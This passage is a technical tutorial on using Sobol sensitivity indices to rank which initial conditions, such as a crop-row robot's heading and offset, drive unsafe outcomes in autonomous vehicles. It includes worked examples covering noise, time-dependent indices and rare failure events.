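# Sobol sensitivity indices for finding which initial conditions make an autonomous system unsafe

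## Initial states, unsafe states and how Sobol indices divide variance

Sobol indices are numbers between 0 and 1 that divide the variance in a model's output among its inputs. They are used in sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs leads to uncertainty in its output. For an autonomous vehicle such as a car, drone or farm robot, the inputs of interest are often its position, speed and heading at the start of a manoeuvre. These always differ slightly from the plan. The vehicle corrects some of these small errors within a second or two, but others grow until it leaves its lane or hits something. Sobol indices rank the starting conditions by how much of the variance in outcomes each one accounts for, alone and together with the others.

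To compute them, an engineer runs the vehicle, or a simulation of it, from many starting points and records what happens. The equations inside can stay unknown. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review a wider family of testing methods with the same property. (A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software acts on the physical world.)

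### From starting state to outcome

A closed-loop system is a vehicle or robot together with the perception and control software that steers it in response to its own state. The loop makes the effect of a starting error hard to guess. The vehicle moves, senses where it now is, corrects and moves again, so an error at the start passes through the software many times before the run ends. From outside, though, the whole run is just a function:

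Y = f(X1, X2, …, Xk, noise)

Here X1 to Xk are the components of the initial state, such as position and speed, and Y is one number that describes how the run went. The noise covers everything random during the run, such as sensor error or changing light. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) sets up the problem similarly, with a black-box system under test in a simulated environment. It calls the environment's random elements disturbances.

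A small farm robot is a convenient example because two numbers describe its state. In *GAS*, Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) simulate a vehicle that drives between two rows of crops to monitor growth and spot weeds. Their method, also called GAS, replaces a slow vehicle simulation with a fast approximation. They adapted the scenario from the TerraSentia, a real, compact four-wheeled robot that carries cameras and a laser scanner and navigates beneath the leaf canopy. *End-to-End Crop Row Navigation via LiDAR-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used this robot in its experiments.

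The robot's heading h is the angle between the direction it points and an imaginary centreline midway between the rows. It ranges from −π to π radians, with 0 meaning straight along the row. The robot's distance d from that centreline ranges from −0.38 to 0.38 metres. The state does not include how far the robot has travelled along the row. An earlier study of a crop-row robot, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), has two position coordinates and a heading in its equations of motion, but there too the controller receives only a heading difference and a distance from the centreline.

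Joshi and colleagues count the robot as safe while |h| is at most π/6 (30 degrees) and |d| is at most 0.228 m. All states outside that rectangle form the unsafe set. The robot hits the crop stems if |d| exceeds 0.228 m. When |h| exceeds π/6, the neural network that processes the camera image becomes highly inaccurate and the robot may be unable to recover, so the run counts as a failure even if the robot hasn't hit anything.

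A simulation run lasts ten seconds and has 100 steps. In each step, the camera takes a picture and the neural network estimates h and d from it. The controller uses this estimate to compute a steering angle, and the robot moves at constant speed from its true state. An error in the estimate therefore affects where the robot moves, which changes the next picture. The picture also depends on the type of crop, its growth stage and the lighting. Joshi and colleagues vary all three, using two types of crop and four growth stages for corn.

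An initial-state perturbation is variation in the starting values, described by a probability distribution. For the robot, Joshi and colleagues base their approximation on independent normal distributions with standard deviations of π/18 (10 degrees) for heading and 0.076 m for distance. Each edge of the safe region is then three standard deviations from the centre, and about one random draw in 185 would land outside the region.

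Before any index makes sense, an analyst has to decide how to treat noise. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, distinguish deterministic simulators, which always return the same output for the same inputs, from stochastic ones, whose repeated runs differ. A stochastic simulator becomes deterministic when every random draw is included as an argument of f, because the same arguments then always give the same Y. Joshi and colleagues do this for their robot. Their simplified model of a single step takes heading, distance and two random numbers that represent the neural network's error, so each of these four inputs can have its own index.

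### Local and global sensitivity

The simplest measure of an input's influence is a derivative, which measures how fast the outcome changes when that input changes slightly from a particular starting state. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, calls this local sensitivity. The global approach considers the function over its whole range of inputs, so it describes the model rather than any single run.

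The robot shows how badly a derivative can mislead. Suppose it starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and let Y be the square of its distance from the centreline one second later. If it steers equally well to both sides, equal errors to the left and right have the same effect on Y, so the derivative of Y is zero with respect to both heading and starting distance. A large enough error in either still puts the robot into the corn, so an engineer who relied on the derivatives alone would wrongly conclude that neither error matters.

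Varying one input at a time over its full range, with the others at their normal values, partly fixes this. It shows that large headings and large distances are each bad, but it doesn't test them together, and a robot is most likely to hit the nearer row when it starts off-centre and pointing towards that row. Newman and colleagues give these missed interactions as the main objection to one-at-a-time designs. Such designs also miss more of the input space as inputs are added. Joining the end points of the single moves gives a shape that fills a sixth of the box of possible inputs when there are three inputs, but only 1/120 when there are five.

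Local analysis needs few model runs, and according to *Sensitivity Analysis*, an introductory text, it gives appropriate answers when the model is linear and its inputs do not interact. A controller that makes only tiny corrections near its target may come close to meeting these conditions. But an engineer seldom knows in advance whether a system does, and the starting states that lead to failure tend to lie far from the nominal one.

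### Variance and conditional expectation

Sobol indices use variance to measure how much an outcome Y varies. Variance is the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean. The indices also use the conditional expectation E[Y | X_i], which is the average outcome over all runs in which input X_i has one particular value while everything else varies as usual.

A tiny invented case shows how the two fit together. Suppose the robot starts either straight or at an angle, and either on the centreline or off it, each with even odds and no noise. Let Y be its smallest clearance from the crops during the run:

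| Start | On the centreline | Off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 cm | 8 cm |
| At an angle | 4 cm | 2 cm |

The mean clearance is 6 cm. The squared distances from it are 16, 4, 4 and 16, so the variance is 10. The row averages are 9 cm for a robot that starts straight and 3 cm for one that starts at an angle. These are the conditional expectations given heading, and their variance is 9, so heading accounts for 9 of the 10 units. The column averages, 7 cm and 5 cm, have a variance of 1, so starting distance accounts for the remaining unit.

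The arithmetic works because of an identity called the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Var(Y | X_i)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the averages, which is 9 for heading. The second is the average variance left once heading is known, which is 1. A first-order Sobol index is the first term divided by the total variance, or 0.9 for heading.

Now suppose the robot with both errors runs 6 cm into the crops, a safety margin of −6. The mean drops to 4 and the variance rises to 38. The row averages are 9 and −1, so heading contributes a variance of 25. The column averages are 7 and 1, so distance contributes 9. These add up to 34, and the remaining 4 comes from the extra 8 cm that the robot loses when both errors occur at once. This remainder is an interaction, which is variance that arises only from the joint values of two or more inputs. Here it makes up 10.5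 per cent of the total, compared with 66 per cent for heading and 24 per cent for distance.

### Dividing the variance among any number of inputs

Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved the general theorem behind this bookkeeping. The paper appeared in Russian, with an English translation in 1993. If the inputs are independent of one another, one can write the function as a sum of pieces of growing size:

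f = f_0 + (sum of all f_i) + (sum of all f_ij) + … + f_12…k

The constant f_0 is the mean of Y. Each f_i depends on a single input and equals E[Y | X_i] − f_0, that is, how far knowledge of X_i moves the expected outcome away from the overall mean. Some statisticians call E[Y | X_i] the main-effect function, as *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) notes. Each f_ij depends on a pair and holds what the pair adds beyond its members:

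f_ij = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f_0

The construction goes on through triples up to a single piece that involves all k inputs. Counting the constant, there are 2^k pieces.

Every piece except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. As a result, the product of two different pieces also averages to zero, and when one squares the sum and takes its mean, all the cross terms vanish. What remains is a plain addition of variances:

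Var(Y) = (sum of all V_i) + (sum of all V_ij) + … + V_12…k

Each V is the variance of the matching piece. Dividing each V by Var(Y) gives the Sobol indices, which add up to exactly 1. Sobol' worked with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the method works for any independent inputs, including the robot's normally distributed headings, because each value can be replaced by its rank within its own distribution. Correlated inputs need separate treatment. If robots that start off-centre also tend to start at an angle, for example, the pieces overlap and the indices no longer add up to 1.

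With ten inputs there are already 1,023 indices, far more than anyone wants to estimate or read. In practice, two for each input do most of the work. The first-order index is the share of variance that X_i explains on its own:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

*Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes the first-order index of X_i as the expected share of variance removed by fixing X_i. If the index for starting heading is 0.6, a docking rail that fixes the robot's starting heading would remove 60 per cent of the outcome's variance, on average over the rail's possible directions.

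Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, added the total index, which takes in every piece where X_i appears, alone or with others:

ST_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X_i]) / Var(Y)

The fraction on the right is the share of Var(Y) from terms that don't involve X_i, so subtracting it leaves the share from terms that do. By the law of total variance, ST_i is also the variance of Y that remains when every input except X_i is fixed, averaged over the values of those inputs and divided by Var(Y).

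An input's first-order index never exceeds its total index, and the gap ST_i − S_i is the share of variance that X_i produces only through interactions with other inputs. If the gap is zero, the input's effect on the outcome doesn't depend on the values of the others. If the gap is wide, an engineer needs to know the rest of the starting state to say what the input does. First-order indices add up to at most 1. Total indices add up to at least 1, because an interaction between two inputs, such as heading and distance, is counted in the total index of each.

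Sobol' warned against ranking inputs by first-order indices when their sum falls well below 1. In his chemistry example, two inputs are the amounts of two elements. Each may have a small index while their joint index is large, which suggests that compounds containing both elements affect the output most. For a vehicle, an analogous case would be a starting speed that is harmless on a straight approach but dangerous on a skewed one.

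He also gave a numerical example with eight inputs. The function is a product of eight factors, one for each input. Two factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six range from 0.75 to 1.25. Each of the two strong inputs has a first-order index of 0.329, and each weak one has 0.021. The interaction between the two strong inputs has an index of 0.110. Including the higher-order terms gives total indices of about 0.50 for each strong input and 0.04 for each weak one. The ranking of the inputs does not change, but the weak inputs' total indices are about twice their first-order indices, and interactions account for about 22 per cent of the variance.

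An engineer deciding which starting variable to control or measure more tightly needs the first-order index, which is the expected fraction of Var(Y) removed by fixing that variable alone. Deciding which variable can safely be dropped from the study requires the total index, because a variable with a first-order index of zero may still act through interactions with others. Sobol' proved bounds on the error from freezing an input, measured as the mean squared difference between the original function and the version with that input frozen, divided by Var(Y). This error is never smaller than the input's total index, and if the frozen value is drawn at random, the error is less than three times the index with probability at least one half. For a total index of 0.01, the error is therefore between 1 and 3 per cent at least half the time.

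The same definitions apply to groups of inputs. The noise in a ten-second run of the robot involves hundreds of random numbers, which don't need separate indices, so we can treat them as one group and the starting conditions as another. The total index of the starting conditions is then 1 minus the first-order index of the noise. If perception errors alone produce 70 per cent of the variance, the starting conditions can account for at most 30 per cent, including interactions.

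Sobol' thought the indices "more or less evident" and considered the main breakthrough of his original paper to be the algorithm, which estimates them from values of f alone. Their simplicity has still been an advantage. Newman and colleagues compared several methods of global sensitivity analysis on three environmental simulators, covering hydrology, water quality and crop growth, and found the first-order and total indices informative and easy to interpret. The methods mostly agreed on the ranking of inputs, and the choice of input ranges was particularly critical for all of them.

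### A worked example

Take Y = X1 + X2 + X1·X2, where X1 and X2 are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

X1 and X2 each have variance 1. Their product has mean 0, so its variance is the mean of X1² times the mean of X2², which is also 1. The three terms are uncorrelated. For instance, the mean of X1·(X1·X2) is the mean of X1² times the mean of X2, which is 0 because X2 has mean 0. The variances therefore add, giving Var(Y) = 3.

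The first-order index of X1 is found by holding X1 fixed and averaging over X2. Both X2 and X1·X2 average to 0, so E[Y | X1] = X1. This has variance 1 out of a total of 3, so S1 = 1/3. The function is symmetric in the two inputs, so S2 = 1/3 as well. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction term, X1·X2. The total index of X1 is 1 minus the share of variance explained by X2 alone. Since E[Y | X2] = X2 has variance 1, ST1 = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. By symmetry, ST2 is also 2/3, and the two total indices add up to 4/3 because each includes the interaction.

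A derivative would have given an answer that depends on where it is evaluated. The slope of Y with respect to X1 is 1 + X2, which equals 1 at the centre, 3 where X2 is 2, and 0 where X2 is −1.

Small changes to the example alter the indices a good deal:

| Output and inputs | S1 | S2 | Interaction | ST1 | ST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1 + X2 + X1·X2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
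| X1·X2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 + X2 + X1·X2, with the mean of X2 at 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

When Y is just the product of X1 and X2, both first-order indices are zero even though Y depends only on these two inputs. Anyone using only first-order indices would discard both. The last row keeps the original function but shifts the centre of X2 from 0 to 1. X1 and X2 previously explained equal shares of the variance, but X1 now explains four times as much as X2. An index can therefore change when either the function or the input distribution changes.

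More generally, if the three terms have coefficients a, b and c, the variance is a² + b² + c², and each term's index is its squared coefficient divided by that sum. *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Sobol' Indices via Basis Decomposition of Polynomial Chaos* (2026) uses a benchmark with the same structure, but its coefficients vary across a square domain. The three indices still sum to 1 at every point, but an input can account for most of the variance in one corner and very little in another.

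A similar calculation works for the crop-row robot if its steering fails and it rolls on in a straight line. If heading h is positive when the robot points towards the side where d is positive, the robot will be roughly d + L·h from the centreline after L metres. With the standard deviations of Joshi and colleagues, 0.076 m and π/18 radians, the two starting errors contribute equally to the variance when L is about 0.44 m. Each then has an index of 1/2, and there is no interaction. After a full metre, heading accounts for 84 per cent of the variance, because the effect of a heading error grows with distance while that of a position error stays constant.

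Crops stand on both sides of the robot, so it hardly matters which way it drifts. The output can therefore be the square of its final distance, which expands to d² + 2L·h·d + L²·h². At the same 0.44 m, the first-order indices fall to 1/4 each, the interaction rises to 1/2 and both total indices become 3/4, even though the robot, its starting errors and its motion are unchanged. The interaction appears because a heading error now raises or lowers the output depending on which side of the centreline the robot started from.

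## Choosing the output: next state, final state or safety margin

A Sobol index is calculated for one output, so the ranking of the starting conditions depends on which number an engineer records from each run. For the crop-row robot, the ranking can reverse within a second of motion. It changes again if the engineer records the robot's smallest distance from the crops instead of its final position.

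### One robot, four outputs

Suppose the robot again rolls straight ahead without steering, now at an assumed speed of 1 m/s. With the same starting errors as before, its distance from the centreline after t seconds is roughly d + t·h and has a variance of

0.076² + t²·(π/18)²

The first term comes from d and the second from h. After 0.1 s, which is one step in the simulation by Joshi and colleagues, the terms are 0.0058 and 0.0003, so starting distance explains 95 per cent of the variance and heading 5 per cent. After 1 s the robot has rolled one metre, and heading explains 84 per cent, as found earlier.

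If the output is the change in distance, t·h, the starting distance cancels out, so heading explains all the variance however long the robot has been rolling.

The last candidate is the smallest safety margin over the run. If only contact with the stems counts as failure, this is 0.228 m minus the robot's greatest distance from the centreline. A robot moving in a straight line is farthest from the centreline at the start or end of its run, so over one second its greatest distance is the larger of |d| and |d + h|, which equals |d + h/2| + |h|/2. The |h|/2 term depends only on heading, but |d + h/2| depends on both inputs and creates an interaction between them.

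| Output | Distance alone | Heading alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance after 0.1 s | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| Distance after 1 s | 16% | 84% | 0 |
| Change in distance | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Smallest margin in the first second | 7% | 70% | 23% |

For the margin, starting distance has a total index of 30 per cent, almost twice its share of the final distance.

Over a short step, the vehicle barely moves, so a state variable mostly explains its own next value. This is a drawback of using the next state as the output, as Joshi and colleagues did for GAS. Using the change in state removes this effect and shows what drives the motion, but the change may be small. After 0.1 s, the change in distance has a standard deviation of 1.7 cm, compared with 7.8 cm for the new distance. Heading then explains all the variation in the change, but that variation hardly affects the new distance yet.

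The state at a fixed later time gives more information about where a run is going, but it can hide what happened on the way. A robot that starts 0.20 m to one side of the centreline and points back towards it at 0.2 radians is exactly on the line after a second, so its final distance is zero even though it started less than 3 cm from the stems.

Crashes can also make the indices hard to estimate. In *A Framework for Variance Based Sensitivity Analysis*, Hefele (2023) studied a model of human drivers in traffic simulations, varying driver characteristics rather than initial states. In one scenario the drivers approached a car travelling at 80 km/h, and the output was their speed after 20 seconds. Some drivers could barely see ahead and hit the car, so their final speed was zero, while the others settled near 80 km/h. The indices varied widely between random seeds, and the confidence intervals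 were still more than ten times too wide after Hefele raised the base sample size from 512 to 2,048. When every driver could see at least ten seconds ahead, the spread shrank and how far ahead they could see no longer had any influence.

The smallest safety margin over a run captures its worst moment and, unlike a yes-or-no output, distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass. The simulator needs to give a meaningful depth of entry into the unsafe set. If every run stops at first contact, all crashes have a margin of zero, so a glancing touch looks the same as a head-on collision.

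The output can also be the total deviation over the whole run. Janon, Nodet and colleagues (2014) used this in *Global sensitivity analysis for the boundary control of an open channel*, which studies a water channel whose gates respond to the measured water level. They squared the deviations from steady flow, integrated them along the channel and over time, and took the square root. Two of their nine uncertain inputs were initial deviations. This output suits studies of how well a controller stabilises a system, but for a vehicle, a brief near-collision can have little effect on the total if the rest of a long run goes well.

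### Combining metres and radians

A vehicle's state has several components, each with its own Sobol indices. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, proposed a single index for a vector of outputs. The index is the sum of the variances that an input explains in each component, divided by the sum of the components' variances. They proved that this equal weighting is the only one, within a broad class, for which rotating the output's coordinates doesn't change the index.

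That property is useful for the two coordinates of a position, but not for a mixture of distances and angles. For the unsteered robot's state after 0.1 s, heading has a combined index of 84 per cent if distance is in metres and angle in radians, but only 5 per cent if distance is in centimetres instead.

*Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2013) includes an alternative that removes the units by weighting the outputs by the inverse of their covariance matrix. But for this robot it gives each input exactly one half at every moment, because the weighting also cancels the effect of the motion. It is more useful to divide each output by its limit in the safe region, which is 0.228 m for distance and π/6 for heading. Heading's combined index is then 51 per cent after 0.1 s and 86 per cent after 1 s.

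### Indices that change during a run

A simulation usually records the whole trajectory, so the same runs can supply an index for every time step. In *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024), Taglieri Sáo, Roustant and de Freitas Maciel call this series a sensitivity map. They reduce the computation by writing each output as a combination of a few basis functions and working with the coefficients.

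Feedback control can change such a series completely. Suppose the robot's steering now works perfectly and turns it at a rate of −4(d + h) radians per second, with current distance in metres and heading in radians. At 1 m/s, its distance from the centreline after t seconds is

e^(−2t)·[(1 + 2t)·d + t·h]

where d and h are again the starting values. After 1 s, starting distance explains 63 per cent of the variance and heading 37 per cent, the reverse of the ranking without steering. The controller straightens the robot before a heading error can carry it far. Heading overtakes distance only after about 3.4 s and then approaches 57 per cent. By that time the standard deviation of the robot's position is about 1 mm, compared with 39 mm after the first second.

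Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*, point out that each index is a share of the variance at its own moment, so a large share of a small variance can look more important than a small share of a large one. Their example is a damped oscillator, which obeys the same kind of equation as the steered robot. Its damping, frequency and initial displacement are uncertain. The balance among the three total indices changes several times, and damping seems to gain influence as the motion dies away, though they consider that rise largely an artefact.

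The oscillator also shows that a sensitivity index computed at a single time can mislead. The displacement is always the initial displacement multiplied by a factor that depends on damping, frequency and time. When the average of that factor is zero, which first happens at about t = 0.55, the first-order index of the initial displacement is also zero, even though the oscillator would not move without an initial displacement.

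An index for the whole run avoids the changing yardstick by integrating before dividing:

(integral over time of the variance explained by X_i) / (integral over time of Var(Y))

For the steered robot, this gives 79 per cent to starting distance and 21 per cent to heading, so the last few millimetres hardly count. For the unsteered robot over its first second, it gives 64 per cent to heading. A plain average of the heading index over that second would be only 49 per cent, because it would weight all moments equally, regardless of their variance.

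In the oscillator example, the aggregated indices settle quickly and give a consistent ranking. Alexanderian and colleagues also extended the result on freezing unimportant inputs so that it covers whole trajectories. If an analyst freezes an input at a random value, the squared error integrated over the run, divided by the integrated variance, is on average twice the input's aggregated total index.

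Aggregated indices still require a choice of horizon. Without steering, the deviations keep growing, and heading's aggregated index approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer. The weights also depend on variance rather than danger, so an input that matters only during half a second beside an obstacle may get a low index. It helps to plot the first-order variances over time without dividing them by the total, as *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) does. Such a plot would show the steered robot's late change of ranking as two curves crossing close to zero.

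Dividing by the output's variance also fails when that variance is zero. *Sensitivity analysis of random linear dynamical systems using quadratic outputs* (2018) assumes a positive variance at every time after the start and treats an exact zero as a rare exception. But a good controller drives the variance towards zero, and the index then becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers that simulation error can easily distort.

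The indices change more sharply when the system switches modes. In another of Hefele's scenarios, drivers came upon a stationary vehicle, and the output was their current speed. At 15 seconds they were still cruising, and desired speed had a total index of almost 1. Over the next two seconds, as one driver after another began to brake, that index fell while those of reaction time, preferred stopping distance and braking strength rose. At 17 seconds reaction time had a first-order index near zero but a total index of roughly 0.45 to 0.65, depending on the random seed, so its effect depended almost entirely on the driver's other characteristics. Hefele considered the indices after 17 seconds uninterpretable, since some vehicles had stopped and others had not yet reached the obstacle. An initial state can have the same kind of effect as reaction time if it determines when a vehicle switches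 from cruising to braking.

In a chaotic system, small initial differences grow exponentially while the outcome stays bounded. A simple stand-in is Y = sin(k·(X1 + X2)), where the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and k grows with the length of the run. Each first-order index equals 1/(2·cosh k²), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. It is 0.48 for k = 0.5, 0.32 for k = 1 and 0.02 for k = 2, where each total index is 0.98. At k = 2, knowing one input barely helps predict Y, although the two together determine it exactly. Over a long enough horizon, ranking inputs by first-order indices is therefore useless for such a system, and the total indices are all close to 1.

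### Perception noise

An analyst can treat perception noise as a further input or average it out.

Iooss and Ribatet (2008), in *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs*, describe the first approach for a whole random sequence, which they group into one input called a macroparameter. Its total index has a simple form:

ST_noise = E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y)

Here X is the full set of other inputs, such as the robot's starting distance and heading. The numerator is the variance among repeated runs from the same start, averaged over all starts.

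One test of the approach used a function with two ordinary inputs and a noise sequence of 100 random numbers, as many as there are steps in the crop-row robot's run. The ordinary inputs had first-order indices of 55 and 21 per cent. The noise had a total index of 25 per cent but a first-order index of zero. It acted only by strengthening or weakening the effect of the first input.

An index for the grouped sequence also includes the effects of earlier errors. A bad camera estimate in the third step can still affect the robot's position in the fiftieth. *Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices* (2014) similarly defines an index at each time for a varying input's entire past, not just its current value.

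Iooss and Ribatet found that adding a switch to turn the noise off in half the runs, and computing an index for the switch, made every index wrong by more than 30 per cent, because half the runs then came from a different model. For the robot, the switch's index would measure the difference between perfect and imperfect cameras, which is separate from how much camera errors vary.

Averaging instead replaces Y with the expected outcome for each initial state, m(X) = E[Y | X]. Zhu and Sudret (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, show that the two treatments always rank inputs identically by first-order index. The numerator is the same, but averaging reduces the denominator from Var(Y) to Var(m(X)), which multiplies every first-order index by 1/(1 − ST_noise). For the test function of Iooss and Ribatet, this raises the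 first-order indices from 55 and 21 per cent to about 73 and 27 per cent.

The difference can be large. Suppose perception noise has a total index of 0.7 and starting distance has a first-order index of 0.2. Averaging the output over the noise raises the index for starting distance to 0.67. Fixing the starting distance would then remove two thirds of the variance in expected outcomes, but only a fifth of the variance among actual runs.

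Averaging over the noise before computing total indices can change the order of the indices as well as their size. Zhu and Sudret use the example Y = X1 + X2·Z, where Z is noise and all three variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With the noise treated as an input, X1 and X2 both have total indices of 0.5. Averaging over Z first leaves only X1, so the total index of X2 drops to zero. Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models*, also object to averaging first, because it makes an input that controls the size of the noise seem irrelevant, however uncertain that input is.

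The robot's heading could act like X2. A steep starting angle might increase the neural network's errors without pushing the robot to either side on average, so the danger would not show up in its expected final position. An analyst can replace the mean with another summary that still gives one number per initial state. One option is the variance of repeated outcomes, which depends entirely on X2 in Zhu and Sudret's example. For a safety margin, a low percentile such as the fifth would show which starting conditions produce bad runs even when the average margin is comfortable.

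Hart and colleagues hold the noise fixed, compute the indices, and repeat this for many noise sequences. Each input then has a distribution of indices instead of a single value. Hefele's analysis used this method with 20 to 40 random seeds per scenario.

Averaging out the noise requires repeated runs from every initial state. In *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), for example, the output is the mean of K independent simulations for each set of inputs. Some noise remains when K is finite. If noise has a total index of 0.7 in single runs, it still accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance of ten-run averages, and the first-order indices are too low by the same proportion. More repetitions reduce this error but leave fewer runs for new initial states, a trade-off that *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (2022) examines.

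When noise counts as an input, first-order indices can be estimated without repeating runs from the same initial conditions. *Non-parametric adaptive estimation of order 1 Sobol indices in stochastic models* (Castellan, Cousien and Tran, 2018) estimates them from single noisy runs by fitting a curve for the average outcome against each input. The usual estimate of an initial condition's total index compares runs that differ in that condition but share the same noise. A simulator can produce such runs by reusing its random seed, but a field trial can't because wind and light can't be reproduced exactly.

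## Sobol indices of the unsafe event itself

Many safety questions concern only whether the vehicle failed, not how close it came to failing. The output is then the unsafe-event indicator, which is 1 if the run reached the unsafe set and 0 otherwise. An engineer can compute the indicator from the same runs as the safety margin, but its Sobol indices may rank the starting conditions quite differently.

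### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

Let Z be the indicator, F the event of failure and p its probability. The mean of Z is p and, because Z² always equals Z, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Among runs with a particular value of X_i, the average of Z is the share that fail, P(F | X_i). The first-order index is therefore

S_i = Var(P(F | X_i)) / (p(1 − p))

*New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast* (Fort, Klein and Rachdi, 2013) reaches the same formula by starting from the quantity an analyst wants to estimate. Its general index is the ordinary Sobol index when that quantity is the mean of the output, and the Sobol index of the indicator when it is the probability that the output exceeds a threshold.

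When failures are rare, P(F | X_i) is hard to estimate directly, because nearly all runs from any given starting value end safely. Bayes' rule turns the problem round:

P(F | X_i = x) = p · f_i|F(x) / f_i(x)

Here f_i is the ordinary density of X_i, and f_i|F is its density among failed runs. If headings near 20 degrees are five times as common among failures as among all runs, a robot that starts near 20 degrees is five times as likely to fail as the average robot. Substituting this into the first formula gives

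S_i = p/(1 − p) · Var(f_i|F(X_i) / f_i(X_i))

where X_i varies according to its ordinary distribution. Someone who has already collected failed runs in order to estimate p can use them again here, without running the simulator any further. According to Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, two research groups arrived at this step independently. Both published it in 2019.

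The indices can also be interpreted using failed runs. Suppose we pick a failed run at random, keep its X_i and redraw all the other inputs. If the new run fails with probability a, then S_i = (a − p)/(1 − p). If we instead redraw only X_i, and the new run is safe with probability b, then ST_i = b/(1 − p). For a rare failure, the total index is therefore almost exactly the probability that redrawing X_i alone would have prevented it.

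### Causes that must coincide

Suppose failure occurs only if two independent inputs, say starting speed and heading, are both in their top 10 per cent. Then p = 0.01, and the variance of Z is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The failure probability given speed is 0.1 if the speed is in its top 10 per cent and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.1 × 0.1² − 0.01² = 0.0009, so the first-order index of speed is 0.0009/0.0099, or about 0.09.

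The density ratio gives the same answer. All failed runs have a speed in the top tenth, so the ratio is 10 there and 0 elsewhere. Its variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1 = 9, so the index for speed is 9 × 0.01/0.99, or 0.09. By symmetry, heading's index is also 0.09. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.82, and each total index is 0.91.

These first-order indices are low, yet keeping the speed out of its top tenth would prevent every failure. The speed's index is low because it measures the average effect of fixing the speed at a random value. Nine times out of ten, that value is below the top tenth and no failures occur. In the tenth case, the failure rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent and the variance of Z becomes 0.09. The average remaining variance is therefore 0.009, only slightly less than the original 0.0099.

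The more conditions a failure requires, the less each one reveals on its own:

| Failure occurs if | p | First-order index of each | All interactions | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two inputs is in its top 10% | 19% | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| both of two inputs are in their top 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| all three of three inputs are in their top 10% | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

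A rare failure can still have high first-order indices if a single input is enough to cause it. About one random draw in 185 starts the crop-row robot outside its safe rectangle, in either heading or distance. That is rarer than the 1 per cent failure above, but the two first-order indices are each just under 0.5 and there is almost no interaction. Low first-order indices for a rare failure therefore suggest that several conditions have to coincide, and the total indices show which inputs are involved.

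### A rare cause that the margin hides

In the second example, a car's margin, its smallest distance from an obstacle, is 10 + 5·X1 metres, with X1 uniform between 0 and 1. A second input, X2, is also uniform between 0 and 1 and has no effect unless it exceeds 0.999, in which case the car hits the obstacle and the margin is −1 metre.

In the safe runs, the margin has a mean of 12.5 metres and a variance of 25/12. Since 99.9 per cent of runs are safe, this variance contributes 0.999 × 25/12 = 2.081 to the total. The 13.5-metre gap between the safe mean and the failures contributes another 0.999 × 0.001 × 13.5² = 0.182, which makes the total variance 2.263. X2 therefore has a first-order index of 0.182/2.263, or about 0.08, and X1 has 0.92. For the unsafe event, X2 has an index of 1 and X1 has 0.

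An analyst who looked only at the margin would rank X2 a distant second, though it causes every crash. The margin's variance comes mostly from differences between safe runs, such as passing at 11 metres or at 14. The margin index of X2 also depends on how the simulator scores a crash. It is 0.07 if failed runs have a margin of zero and 0.20 if their margin is −10. Neither the differences between safe runs nor the scoring of crashes affects the index for the event.

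The indicator ignores near misses, and its sample variance is zero until some run fails, so rare failures take many runs to analyse by plain random sampling. It also doesn't always rank the inputs differently from the underlying output. Fort and colleagues add two exponentially distributed inputs with different means and define the event as the sum exceeding a threshold. The size of the indices varies with the threshold, but in their three cases the order of the inputs is the same as for the sum itself.

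### Estimating the indices from failed runs

The density-ratio formula needs a sample of failures and an estimate of f_i|F. Methods that steer successive batches of runs towards the unsafe set can supply the sample and p. Kernel density estimation then estimates f_i|F by placing a small bell curve on each failed run's value of X_i and adding the curves.

Ehre and colleagues tested this on a function of three correlated normal inputs with p of about 0.5 per cent. With 40,000 runs steered by improved cross-entropy, the first-order indices varied by 2 to 3 per cent between repeated analyses. When subset simulation steered the 40,000 runs instead, they varied by 8 to 18 per cent. Indices from one conventional estimator varied by 9 to 38 per cent with 2.5 million runs, and those from another varied by 23 to 70 per cent with 7.5 million.

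Total indices are much harder. The formula for them is

ST_i = 1 − p/(1 − p) · Var(f_~i|F(X_~i) / f_~i(X_~i))

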